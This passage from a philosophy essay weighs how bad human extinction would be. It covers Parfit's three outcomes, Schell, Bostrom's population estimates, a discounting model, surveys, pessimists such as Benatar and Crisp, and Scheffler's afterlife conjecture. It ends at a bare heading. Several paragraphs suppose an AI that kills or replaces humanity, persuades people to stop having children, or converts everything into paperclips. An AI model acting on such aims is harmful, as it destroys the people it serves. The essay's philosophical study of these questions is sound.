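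Finneron-Burns tests several definitions against four cases in which either the species or its achievements survive without the other. In the first, a catastrophe leaves too few people to ever rebuild the population, though they can feed themselves and have children. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, all humans live wretched lives, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. In the fourth, humans are replaced by AI systems or by human minds copied into computers, which reason, make discoveries and flourish. The table shows whether humanity survives on each definition.

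| Case | Humanity is the species | Humanity is reason, culture and flourishing, in any being | Humanity is human beings who have these things |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few survivors who can't rebuild | Yes | No | No |
| A virus that destroys reason | Yes | No | No |
| Wretched lives for everyone | Yes | No | No |
| Replacement by flourishing AI | No | Yes | No |

Finneron-Burns suspects that people who worry about extinction would find the first three cases about as troubling as extinction itself, which suggests that they value more than the existence of human bodies. But if they value only what those bodies can do, it is hard to see why they should mind the fourth. The philosopher Derek Shiller accepts this consequence and argues that, if artificial minds would live significantly better lives than ours, we should arrange our own extinction to free resources for them. Finneron-Burns prefers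 the definition in the last column because it fits what many people care about. She concludes that replacement would be extinction, and that the continuation of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction.

A definition cannot establish the second half of that conclusion. Someone could agree that humanity would be extinct and still think a universe with happy machines is better than a dead one. Her definition also oddly implies that humanity could be over while billions of miserable people were still alive and needed help. Keeping the ordinary meaning of extinction, the lasting absence of human beings, is simpler. Replacement by AI clearly counts as extinction in that sense, and how bad it would be is a separate question.

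### How three kinds of view judge the case

Philosophical views about how bad extinction would be fall into three broad groups. On an *equivalence view*, extinction is no worse than the suffering and deaths it involves, so an ending without suffering or early deaths would not be bad at all. On a *further-loss view*, the absence of people afterwards is bad too, for instance because of the happiness or scientific discoveries that will never exist. *Pro-extinctionists* believe that this absence would be better than humanity's survival. Nearly everyone in all three groups would agree that it would be terrible for a superintelligence to slaughter humanity.

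If a superintelligence persuaded everybody, by honest argument and without pressure, to stop having children, there would be nothing to regret on an equivalence view. On a further-loss view, this could still be one of the worst things ever to happen. Most pro-extinctionists would welcome it. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose motto is "May we live long and die out", already wants people to stop having children voluntarily. If the superintelligence instead killed everyone instantly and without warning, people who hold an equivalence view would have to decide whether Epicurus was right that a painless death harms nobody.

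The existence of AI successors matters a great deal on a further-loss view but not on an equivalence view, which holds that everything that counts has happened by the time the last person dies. If the further loss consists of future happiness, and AI systems would be just as happy, the successors make up for it and only the harm to the people who die is left. Barnett's argument thus leads someone with a further-loss view to the same verdict as an equivalence view, provided the successors are good enough. If the loss includes things only humans can have, such as human families and friendships, no successors could make up for all of it.

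Pro-extinctionists also have reasons to dislike replacement. Many want humanity to end because life contains so much suffering, and machines that could suffer might multiply it. Others want the rest of nature to recover, but it would not if AI systems covered the land with factories and solar panels.

### What we would need to know about the successors

*Should The Future Be Human?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an AI that would replace humanity without preserving anything of value. It turns everything it can reach into paperclips, including the records of human history, because they contain atoms it can use. It isn't conscious, makes no art, has no interest in philosophy, and does science only to make paperclips faster. Its author expects the actual outcome to fall somewhere between this and a much happier one.

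We would need to know at least three things before saying that a particular AI would carry on as a new generation does. It would have to be able to survive without us, have experiences that were good on the whole, and keep worthwhile aims without humans to correct it. Engineers could probably settle whether it would survive. Whether it has experiences is much harder to establish, because a system trained on human writing can describe joy or pain fluently whether or not it feels anything. Its aims might also change as it redesigned itself, so good behaviour today is limited evidence of how it would behave in a thousand years.

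Someone who is 80% confident of each of these three things, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51% confident that all three are true. To call the successors our heirs in more than name, we would also need to know that they would care about what people had made and left unfinished. We would have to learn all this beforehand, because a takeover that killed everyone would leave no people to check.

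## The view that extinction is worse because it ends future generations

Barnett's argument grants, at least for the sake of discussion, that if nothing replaced humanity, the loss of its future would be a disaster over and above the deaths. The most influential case for counting that loss is a short passage near the end of a long book. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asks readers to compare three outcomes:

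1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the people in the world.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, the death of 99% of people, and the death of everyone. Hardly anyone would dispute that peace is the best of these and the death of everyone the worst. He expected most people to say that the greater difference is between peace and the death of 99%, but he believed that the difference between the death of 99% and the death of everyone is "very much greater".

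Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. He would be wrong if only the number of deaths mattered. Today, the 99% war would kill about 8.1 billion people, and killing everyone would add only another 82 million deaths. Parfit's reason is the future that survivors could have. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. The 82 million survivors might rebuild civilization and continue that history, but killing them too would remove that chance.

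If births continued at the present rate of about 132 million a year, about 1.3 × 10^17 more people would be born over a billion years, or 16 million for each person now alive. Even if the survivors of a catastrophe had only one chance in a thousand of recovering, killing them as well would mean an expected loss of future people equal to about 16,000 times the present population.

Parfit thought two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians hold the *total view*, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in all the lives ever lived. They would consider the destruction of humanity the greatest conceivable crime because it would vastly reduce the possible sum of happiness. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. Its members would object to extinction because the highest achievements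 in these areas probably lie ahead. Parfit's example is non-religious ethics, which he says many people have studied systematically only since about 1960.

Parfit's conclusion that extinction would be far worse than near-extinction assumes that people who may never exist count morally, which many person-affecting views deny. It also assumes that humanity would not succumb to some other danger soon after surviving the first. In the same chapter, Parfit admitted that he had not found a satisfactory theory of what we owe to future people, so he was more confident in his conclusion than in any theory that would explain it.

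### Why births make one death different from the end of everyone

Two years earlier, the American journalist Jonathan Schell had separated the loss of future people from the deaths of living people by imagining each without the other. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) describes a nuclear war that kills billions but leaves a few million people on a habitable planet, and the species may one day recover. He also describes a substance that sterilizes everyone but does them no other harm. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day", yet the world would slowly empty. A nuclear war that killed everyone would cause both losses. Schell feared that people overwhelmed by the thought of billions of deaths would never notice the loss of all later generations.

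The sterilization case is a good test of the reply that everyone dies anyway, because in this case everyone dies on the day they would have died regardless. If the outcome is still a disaster, the deaths can't be the reason, and the fact that people are mortal doesn't make it any less bad. Some of the harm falls on people already alive, such as couples who wanted children and the last old people, who would have no one to look after them. Someone who thinks these harms are all that is wrong with the outcome holds an equivalence view. Schell thinks there is a further loss, "in a sense even huger" than the untimely death of everyone in the world.

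Schell distinguishes extinction from death by its effect on births: "Death cuts off life; extinction cuts off birth." An organism is bound to die, but a species has no fixed lifespan, because new members are born at roughly the rate at which old ones die. Human births today outnumber deaths by more than two to one. Lewis's remark that 100 per cent of us die has been true of every generation, but those deaths have never threatened humanity's survival, because each generation had children first.

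The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, likewise observes that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. He writes that the key difference seems to be that "they will be survived by others". The disagreement is about how much that matters and why.

Schell imagines someone who finds extinction redundant because their own death will already take everything from them, and who even finds some comfort in the thought of dying along with everyone else. He answers that they have misidentified the loss. Everyone now alive has already been born, so the end of birth can't be a selfish concern for anyone. It threatens the world people share, including the institutions and works that outlast each of them. Samuel Scheffler has developed a similar idea about how far our own projects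 depend on successors. Schell also thinks extinction is less terrible than death in one respect, because people can avoid it. That is a reason to direct effort toward preventing extinction, and our own unavoidable mortality is a poor reason to neglect it.

Schell misleadingly writes that extinction locks up future people in "the nothingness before life", as if they were waiting there to be let out. He recognizes the difficulty, and asks whether we should picture the unborn lined up in "a sort of fore-life". Clearly we shouldn't, since people who are never born can't be disappointed at missing out on life. We therefore have to state the loss impersonally, as a world with far fewer good lives in it than it might have had.

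### Estimates of how many people could live

Parfit was thinking of people on Earth. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how many people could live if humanity spread through the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes ours. If each of its roughly 10^13 stars could support ten billion people, 10^23 people could be alive at once. The figure Barnett cites comes from this estimate.

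A second estimate supposes that computers could run human minds. Bostrom takes from earlier work the figure that a star's energy could power about 10^42 operations a second, and assumes that simulating a brain needs at most about 10^17. All the stars together could then support

10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

minds at a time, or about 10^38 lives per century. He mentions another researcher's estimate of 10^46 lives per century but doesn't rely on it, because no known technology comes close to using energy so efficiently. He says that the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

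Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should give reducing existential risk far higher priority than settling space quickly, even though, on the smaller estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the supercluster. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could now cause would last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, so a utilitarian should accept a delay of at least that length to lower existential risk by one percentage point.

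The same paper contains the beginnings of Bostrom's 2026 argument for accepting a large risk from AI. Towards the end, he says that for a utilitarian concerned mainly with people who exist now, extinction would be bad chiefly because it would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He places this "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but not the only thing that matters. If some of those people might live long enough to benefit from advanced technology, such a utilitarian would also have a reason to want it quickly. The two papers' conclusions differ largely because they count different people. On the total view, reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a wait of 10 million years. In the 2026 model, which counts only the living, the best delay at a 20% risk is eight months, which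 lowers the risk by 1.4 points.

Someone who finds talk of superclusters absurd can still accept that future generations are the larger part of the loss. If the people now alive have an average of 40 years left, extinction today would take around 330 billion years of life from them. The 132 million people born each year can expect about 73 years each, or 9.6 billion years in total. If a future year of life counts as much as a present one, the loss of about 34 years of births would outweigh the loss to everyone killed. Birth rates are falling, so it would take somewhat longer than that, but still only decades.

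The argument also holds if future people are given much less weight than present people. If each counted for a millionth as much, the 1.3 × 10^17 people of the next billion years would together still count for sixteen times as much as everyone alive today. The argument does not hold if future people are given no weight or if their lives would be bad.

### A model of mortality, extinction and patience

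In *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner put Schell's contrast between death and birth into a formal model. They begin with the remark that we will all die but "had better not all die on the same day". One reason to discount a later benefit, or value it less, is that a person may not live to enjoy it. Growiec and Prettner ask whether it matters if the person dies alone or along with everyone else.

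In their model, humanity ends in any given year with probability M. While it survives, each person dies with probability m, which for simplicity is the same at every age. A person is therefore still alive a year from now with probability (1 − M)(1 − m), and someone purely selfish values their future at

Σ (1 − M)^t (1 − m)^t u(c_t),

where c_t is what they consume in year t and u(c_t) is the wellbeing they get from it. Such a person discounts the future at a rate of about m + M. They have no reason to care which of the two risks kills them.

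Now suppose the person cares about the whole family line, and counts a descendant's wellbeing exactly as much as their own. Each year the family shrinks by the factor 1 − m through deaths and grows by the factor 1 + b through births, so the family discounts each year by the factor

(1 − M)(1 − m)(1 + b).

If births exactly replace deaths, (1 − m)(1 + b) equals 1, so mortality drops out and only 1 − M is left. The family then discounts the future only because humanity might end, and no number of births protects it against that.

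To see how much difference this makes, suppose a project will pay $100 in fifty years and, for simplicity, that wellbeing is proportional to money. The table shows what the payment is worth today.

| Yearly chance that a person dies (m) | Yearly chance of extinction (M) | Worth to a selfish person | Worth to a family line of constant size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | $58 | $95 |
| 1.9% | 0.1% | $36 | $95 |
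| 1% | 1% | $37 | $61 |

Adding 0.9 percentage points to the death rate has almost the same effect on the selfish person as adding them to the extinction risk. The higher death rate doesn't affect the family as long as more births make up for it, but the higher extinction risk takes away more than a third of the value. An extinction risk of 1% a year comes to nearly 10% over a decade, close to Hubinger's estimate for AI.

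Growiec and Prettner also consider an evolutionary version of the model, in which a child counts for less than the parent because it carries only about half of the parent's genes. Births then offset only part of the risk of death, so mortality still causes some discounting. The extinction risk counts in full, as it does in every version except one where people know the date of extinction in advance. In that version, a selfish person discounts only for their own chance of dying, and a family line of constant size would not discount the years before extinction at all. So although the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, only the chance of an earlier end is a reason to value the next thousand years less.

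The model thus reverses the usual reply. People who care about those who come after them can accept their own mortality and still plan for the distant future, because others will be there to benefit. In the model, successors can make up for any death except those in an extinction, which leaves no successors. But this result depends on assuming that a descendant's enjoyment is a perfect substitute for one's own. When a widower's niece has a baby, the birth doesn't cancel his loss, and on the deprivation account it doesn't cancel his wife's loss of the years she had ahead of her. Births replace the dead from the standpoint of a family or of the world's total wellbeing, but they don't compensate the person who died.

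The paradox in the paper's title comes from treating prevention as an investment. People who come to believe that extinction is more likely become less patient, so they are less willing to pay now for later benefits, including a safer world. If the project in the table cost $70, the family line would fund it at a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, but not at 1%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger reduces the incentive to prevent it, which increases the danger further. They offer this as one explanation of why societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes from climate change, pandemics and AI.

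They allow an exception. People who believe a measure would lower the risk can approve it and lower their estimate of the risk at the same time. This exception covers most of the cases that matter here, because people rarely propose safety measures they expect to fail. Lowering this decade's risk from 10% to 9% adds one percentage point to humanity's chance of having a future beyond it, as does lowering the risk from 2% to 1%. The higher starting risk is no reason to value the reduction less, unless it also suggests that later decades will be just as dangerous.

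The paradox better fits safety work that may take decades to produce results, such as building international institutions, because people who expect the world to end before then have less reason to begin. It may also describe people who have concluded that nothing will help. Growiec and Prettner predict the effect on people's patience from theory and don't test whether hearing about extinction risk makes anyone more short-sighted.

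### What people say about Parfit's comparison

Parfit only guessed at what most people would think. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 Oxford students. It also surveyed 71 people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. They were recruited through groups concerned with existential risk and through the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.

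The psychologists changed Parfit's wording slightly, replacing peace with "no catastrophe" and the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe. They also lowered the lesser catastrophe's death toll from 99% of people to 80%, to make a recovery more believable. Participants ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and everyone dying worst then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80% dying or that between 80% and everyone dying.

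Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras. In another, it made people sterile without killing them, much as in Schell's example. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences and a statement that humanity could recover from the death of 80%. In the last, participants read that, unless everyone died, humanity would go on for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many gave Parfit's answer, that the step from 80% to everyone is the larger one.

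| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People working on or committed to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future if anyone survives | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

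Parfit correctly predicted how most people would answer. The result is more striking because the experiment changed the figure to 80%, which should have made Parfit's own answer easier to give. The lesser catastrophe kills 99 times as many people as the further step to extinction in his version, but only four times as many in the experiment.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and give little thought to what comes later. The zebra version supports this, since participants presumably felt less for individual zebras and so thought more about the species. The sterility version is harder to interpret. It raised the figure significantly in Britain, but the smaller rise in the United States could have been chance. Even in Britain, most participants saw a bigger difference between nobody and 80% of people becoming sterile than between 80% and everyone. That makes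 sense if they were thinking of how many people would be unable to have children they wanted.

Once participants heard that the future would be good, most of them gave Parfit's answer. Among British participants, the reminder about the long term raised the share giving that answer from 23% to 50%, and the description of a very good future raised it to 77%. But that description also made the future long and added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so the results can't isolate the effect of happiness. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, suggested after a quick reading that the wording was rather like "leading the witness". It also noted that the answers were quick, hypothetical choices from online samples that probably don't represent either country. The results show at least that people don't strongly resist Parfit's answer when they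 hear the case for it.

The percentages also exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes in some other order, which in the plain version was 17% of the British participants and about a third of the Oxford students. Participants who did better on a short test of reflective thinking were more likely to agree with Parfit. The psychologists take this as a hint that careful thought favours his view, but the evidence is weak, because the ability to resist a tempting wrong answer to a puzzle may have little to do with good judgement about the value of future lives.

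Later surveys have asked related questions without repeating Parfit's comparison. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed two American samples and one Chinese sample, of 143 to 251 people each. Across the samples, 66% to 70% said extinction within about a century would be bad, 7% to 9% said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither. In the earlier work, 78% of 183 Americans called extinction bad when the only other option was "not bad". The results agree closely, though they are not fully independent because the two teams share an author.

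Coleman and colleagues asked Americans why extinction would be bad. The respondents most strongly endorsed three reasons: the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. So people do care about the future when someone brings it up, even though most participants in the earlier experiments overlooked it or gave it less weight when comparing two catastrophes.

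People's priorities are less clear. In one American sample, about 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority. A later sample ranked it sixth among eight issues, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American thought extinction would need to be 30% likely this century to come first, and the typical Chinese respondent said 40%. They estimated the actual likelihood at 5% and 15%, respectively. Another experiment first asked people how high the risk to a city of a million would have to be to come first. This lowered the threshold for human extinction by about half but didn't change people's priorities. Ten to fifteen minutes of training in multiplying probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either.

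Coleman and colleagues suggest that some people may see little point in reducing the risk because they believe extinction is inevitable. Their reasoning would match the cosmic half of Lewis's reply, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

Surveys cannot settle whether future generations matter, just as a poll could not have settled whether slavery was wrong. But these surveys do show that not everybody already agrees with Parfit, and that ordinary people do not care only about the living. The second finding is a problem for Decker, who wants policy to follow the preferences of people alive today. Those preferences include some concern for later generations, and it seems to grow when people think about them. But answers that move from 23% to 77% when the description changes are not settled preferences, and a government that wanted to follow them would first have to decide which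 description was fair.

### Whether the future would be good

Extinction looks much worse when the future is described as free of war and sadness, but nobody can promise such a future. The 183 participants in the American survey expected, on average, a future only slightly better than the present. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction worse.

Bostrom considers it a modest assumption that future lives would be worthwhile, because people commonly think even present lives are worthwhile, and a civilization able to settle the stars could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. The assumption is plausible, but the whole argument from numbers depends on it. If future lives were bad on balance, multiplying them by 10^23 would make humanity's survival an enormous misfortune.

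Parfit returned to the question in 2011, in the last book published in his lifetime, asking whether the good in the future would outweigh the suffering and whether it would all be worth it. Mogensen reports that Parfit's discussion is short and inconclusive. Parfit leaned towards yes, writing that our descendants "might, I believe, make the future very good", but Mogensen points out that "might" is much weaker than "will". Toby Ord likewise describes his hopes for humanity as being about potential and not prophecy.

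The South African philosopher David Benatar is confident of the opposite. In a passage that Mogensen quotes, he writes that it would be better "all things considered" if human life and all other conscious life ended. His best-known argument compares existing with never existing. If a person exists, their pain is bad and their pleasure is good. If they never exist, the absence of their pain is good, even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of their pleasure isn't bad, because nobody misses it. Never existing therefore has an advantage and no drawback, and Benatar concludes that coming into existence is always a harm.

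The argument applies to every life that contains any pain, so it implies that ninety happy years with a single pinprick would not be worth starting. Most people will doubt one of its premises sooner than accept that, and the premise about pleasure is the most likely to be wrong. Parfit suggests that being brought into existence can be good for a person even though never existing would not have been worse for them. McMahan makes a similar claim about the value of living on in his fallback reply to Epicurus. If Parfit is right, pleasure can count in favour of a life even though nobody would have missed it if that life had never begun.

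Benatar also argues that people overrate their own lives because they forget past suffering and get used to hardship. No doubt they sometimes do, but people who have got used to a hardship usually suffer less from it, and it would take strong evidence to show that billions of people who are glad to be alive are mistaken.

### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

A more limited form of pessimism accepts that most lives are good but denies that this is enough to show that extinction would be bad overall. The Oxford philosopher Crisp (2021) grants in *Would extinction be so bad?* that extinction would plausibly be bad for many people now alive, but he thinks its overall value is an open question. He suspects that we fail to appreciate how bad extreme agony is. In a passage that BioEdge (2025) quotes, he says it is not unreasonable to think that an hour of torture can never be "counter-balanced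 by any amount of positive value". If so, the best outcome might be for an asteroid to end everything at once. He also cites Bernard Williams's remark that if we really grasped the suffering in the world and acted on it, "surely we would annihilate the planet, if we could".

Crisp (2021) claims only that extinction might be good, and that people should think about the question much more than they have.

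Crisp's *Pessimism about the future* develops the idea that some evils are so bad that no quantity of good can compensate for them, which philosophers call a discontinuity in value. It also discusses a well-known difficulty for this idea, the spectrum problem. Two hours of pain very slightly milder than torture seem at least as bad as one hour of torture, and four hours of pain slightly milder than that seem at least as bad again. After enough such steps we reach an extremely long but mild headache. If each step is right, the headache is at least as bad as the torture, and no amount of good could outweigh it either. To avoid this conclusion, a believer in discontinuities has to say that somewhere in the series, a barely noticeable reduction in pain turns an evil that no good can outweigh into one that enough good can. That is hard to believe, though some people find it easier to believe than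 that enough pleasant afternoons could make up for torture.

Applied to a single life, the view also implies that a person who knew they would suffer an hour of agony at eighty would do better to die painlessly at twenty, however happy the sixty years between would be. But many people who have lived through extreme pain are glad to have gone on living. Crisp could answer that they no longer remember how bad it was, but it is not obvious that a person's judgement during agony should always override their judgement before and afterwards.

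Even if Crisp is right about agony, his argument concerns the end of all sentient life on Earth, which human extinction need not bring about. Mogensen observes that an engineered pandemic would be unlikely to threaten distantly related animals, so wild animals would go on suffering as they do now, and the only species that might one day have helped them would be gone. Other pessimists think animals would still be better off without us. The philosopher Todd May, for example, points to the torment people inflict on animals, which he expects to increase. This is a serious objection to the belief that humanity's survival is good for the world as a whole, but its strength depends on whether people keep farming animals as they do now. Mogensen adds that, given this record, people might treat conscious machines no better.

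### How far doubts about the future weaken the case

Nobody knows how good the future will be, but we can work out how confident an optimist needs to be. Suppose the future will turn out well with probability p, containing a net amount of good G, and otherwise turn out badly, with a net amount of bad B. As far as future lives are concerned, survival is better than extinction if

pG > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(G + B).

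The loss of future generations makes extinction worse only if the probability of a good future, p, is high enough. If a bad future would be as bad as a good one would be good, p has to be above 50%. If it would be ten times as bad, p has to be above about 91%. If it would contain agony that no good can outweigh, even 99.9% is not enough. People who agree on p can therefore reach opposite conclusions about extinction because they weigh happiness against suffering differently.

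Optimists can point out that people generally try to improve their own and their children's lives, that their power to do so has grown, and that few want suffering for its own sake. Pessimists can point out that people also cause suffering as a by-product of getting what they want, as in factory farming, and that more power could multiply that suffering.

Someone who is undecided also has a reason to prefer survival for now, because extinction cannot be reversed. If people later learned that the future would be terrible, they could still stop having children and let humanity end peacefully. This reason is weaker than it first seems, because in many of the worst futures the people with power would not notice or care about the suffering.

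These doubts challenge the claim that the loss of future generations makes extinction astronomically bad, but they don't support the claim that extinction matters little because everyone dies anyway. A pessimist objects to what future lives would contain, and would object just as much if people lived for a thousand years. Thinking the future will be bad also doesn't make it acceptable to kill the people already here. Benatar distinguishes a life that is not worth starting from one that is not worth continuing, and he regards death as a further misfortune for those who have been born. Someone who can't tell whether the future will be good or bad may decide to leave future generations out of the calculation, but the people now alive would still count in full.

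## Reasons to preserve humanity other than the welfare of future people

Someone who doubts that future lives will be happy may still want humanity to continue for other reasons. Many people, if asked why they would mind having no successors, would give reasons other than the happiness of strangers. They might mention their children, the cure they are working towards, or the language they hope their grandchildren will speak. Even Lenman, who thinks the date of extinction does not matter from an impersonal standpoint, accepts that wanting successors who will remember us and our work can be central to an ethical life. Philosophers have developed several accounts from reasons like these, and most of these accounts do not rely on the total view's claim that additional happy people make the world better.

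### Scheffler's two thought experiments

Scheffler (2012), who does not believe in life after death, uses "the afterlife" to mean that other people will go on living after we die. To find out how much their survival matters to us, *The Afterlife* asks its audience to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death.

If people learned that an asteroid would destroy the Earth after they died, few would dismiss the news because they wouldn't be there to see it. Scheffler infers that we care about more than our own experiences. We also don't seem to care only about the overall balance of good and bad, since few of us would begin by weighing the joy the asteroid would end against the torture and injustice it would also end. We want the particular people and things we value to last.

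Scheffler thinks many activities would seem less worthwhile under this threat, including much political campaigning, making buildings safe in earthquakes, and keeping traditions alive. Cancer research is especially vulnerable, because success may be decades away and most of the benefit would go to people living after that. People would be less eager to have children, who would die no later than thirty days after them. Comfort and pleasure would probably be affected least, though he isn't sure what people would still find comforting.

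A cancer researcher may keep working even though she knows she will die before anyone finds a cure. But she would lose heart if she learned that everyone else would soon die too. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of others matters more to us than our own, because many of the things we care about matter to us only if other people survive.

A sceptic could say the example only shows that pursuing a goal nobody can reach is pointless. Scheffler agrees that it is pointless, but finds it remarkable that people so readily pursue goals they expect others to reach after their own deaths. He also considers the objection that many things, such as oxygen, have to be in place before anything matters to us, without being especially important in themselves. But we would see the coming end of humanity as a reason to think our work less worthwhile, whereas we wouldn't see a mineral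 deficiency that way, even if it made us lose interest in the work.

The asteroid would also kill our friends and families, and that is horrible enough to hide our other reactions. Scheffler therefore uses a second case with no early deaths, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born anywhere for more than twenty-five years. Schell also imagined universal sterility, but he was mainly concerned with the people who would never be born, while Scheffler asks what would happen to those still alive. In the novel, suicides increase and boredom becomes universal. People lose interest in sex, and the government opens pornography shops to revive it. The narrator still has books, music and wine, but rarely enjoys them.

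Scheffler does not insist on these details. His *afterlife conjecture* is only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them.

### Why nobody treats the deaths of everyone alive as an emergency

Everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon, yet world leaders hold no crisis meetings about it and nobody lists it among the world's major problems. Scheffler thinks people are calm about this partly because they expect others to live on after them. Inevitability alone can't explain the calm, because he thinks people would see universal infertility as a catastrophe even if the end of humanity seemed just as inevitable. Extinction would take away the expectation that others will live on, so his explanation suggests that our calm about ordinary death is a poor model for how to think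 about extinction, even though we will all die anyway.

If Scheffler is right, Lewis's advice to carry on with ordinary life despite the threat of atomic war is easiest to follow for people who believe that somebody will survive such a war.

Scheffler thinks successors help us partly by making the future less alien. If people who care about us outlive us, the world after our death is "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Belonging to a nation or a tradition can have a similar effect, and groups last longer than friends do. Although our friends will soon die too, and their memories with them, Scheffler says it isn't clear what people do wrong when they take comfort in their friends' survival, since they make no mistake in reasoning and believe nothing false.

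All this rests on thought experiments and a novel, and Scheffler says he is describing only his own attitudes and those of anyone who shares them. The despair in James's world might have other causes. Part of it may be shock, since its inhabitants grew up expecting humanity to last. Scheffler doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would do better, because he thinks they would lack confidence in what they did from the start, but this is a guess. The last generation would also grow old with nobody younger to nurse them or repair the power lines. If reliable machines did that work, being the last generation would probably still seem bleak to many people, though less so than in the novel.

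The conjecture also applies only to people who know that the end is coming. An AI that killed everyone without warning would leave nobody time to lose heart, but it would still prevent much of what its victims wanted from happening. The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished desires that depend on staying alive from those that do not. Scheffler takes up this distinction in an extract in Oxford University Press' *Woody Allen, P.D. James, and Bernard Williams walk into a philosophy book…*. A woman wants a cavity filled only if she will go on living, but she may want her children to grow up even if she isn't there to see it. That wish can still come true if she dies in a car accident, but not if everyone dies. Extinction would therefore take away her remaining years and also defeat a wish that her death alone would not. Since she is alive now, even someone who cares only about existing people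 can count this as a loss.

### The boy in *Annie Hall*

Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife* quotes a scene from Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer stops doing his homework because he has read that the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. His mother asks, "What has the universe got to do with it?" and a doctor assures him that it won't happen for billions of years.

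Scheffler says the scene is funny because the end is so remote. If the universe were going to end soon after Alvy's natural lifespan, it might be a serious question whether he still had reason to do his homework. Scheffler then asks why a distant end doesn't affect us as a near one would, and says he has a "nagging sense that perhaps we should be" affected.

Critics use the example against him, arguing that humanity ends in both cases. If Alvy should get on with his homework despite the distant end, people facing a near end should carry on too. If those people would be right to despair, so is Alvy.

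Even if humanity's end is unavoidable, its date can matter a great deal to projects that take time. A student who needs three years to finish a degree has good reason to care whether her university closes next year or in two centuries. Work on a cancer cure that is thirty years away would be wasted if the world ended in twenty years, but would benefit two decades of patients if it ended in fifty. Hardly any researcher's plans, however, depend on whether the end comes in a million years or a billion.

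A subtler version of the criticism, which is harder to answer, is that if each generation's work had value only because of the next, the last generation's work would have none, and so neither would the work of any generation before it, back to Alvy's homework. To stop this regress, we have to deny that all value comes from successors. A child who recovers from leukaemia benefits even if she never has grandchildren. But if being cured or loved is worth something in itself, the last generation would also have plenty worth doing, and Scheffler's conjecture is true of fewer activities than James's novel suggests. Nurses in an infertile world would have as much reason to go to work as ever, even though teachers would have no pupils.

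With that limit, the account is compatible with both individual mortality and the eventual end of humanity. It assumes that people die, and they need successors only for the next few generations or centuries. Like Handfield's model, it therefore gives people a strong reason to postpone an imminent end but only a weak reason to postpone a very distant one.

### Humanity as something valuable in itself

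Scheffler starts from what people care about, but Frick argues that humanity would be worth preserving even if people did not care. He thinks it has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as natural wonders, great works of art and cultures are. As Fanciullo (2024) presents the argument in *Why prevent human extinction?*, which criticizes it, responding properly to something with final value requires being disposed to ensure that it survives. Someone who would make no effort to stop Venice from sinking, for example, would not really value it for its own sake. In later work, Scheffler gives a similar reason for extending the chain of generations that does not depend on anybody's attachments.

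Frick's account can explain Parfit's comparison without counting future lives. If a fire destroys 99 of the 100 copies of a book, the book survives and can be reprinted. If the last copy burns too, the book itself is lost. People matter individually in a way that copies do not, so a war that killed 99% of them would still be appalling. But the deaths of the last 1% would also destroy humanity, which Frick thinks we have reason to preserve.

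The deaths of individuals don't threaten this value, just as a language can outlive everybody who speaks it today. The certainty of an eventual end doesn't remove the reason for preservation either. Conservators keep paintings out of direct sunlight even though they know that none will last for ever. On Frick's account, a later end is better, other things being equal. But a million more years of misery would not be worth having, because he says our reason is to ensure that humanity flourishes, "not that humanity grimly soldiers on".

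Humanity may not belong on a list with paintings and cultures. Wells, who regards a species as a category for sorting organisms, would leave it off. Frick can reply that he values a way of living with a history, however biologists classify organisms. But the argument from final value has little to offer someone who has thought about that history and doesn't want to prolong it. The comparison with art is also less helpful than it seems, because we want the manuscript of a great novel to last as long as possible but don't want its story to go on for ever. How far the comparison supports preserving humanity depends on whether humanity is more like the manuscript or the story.

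### Unfinished projects

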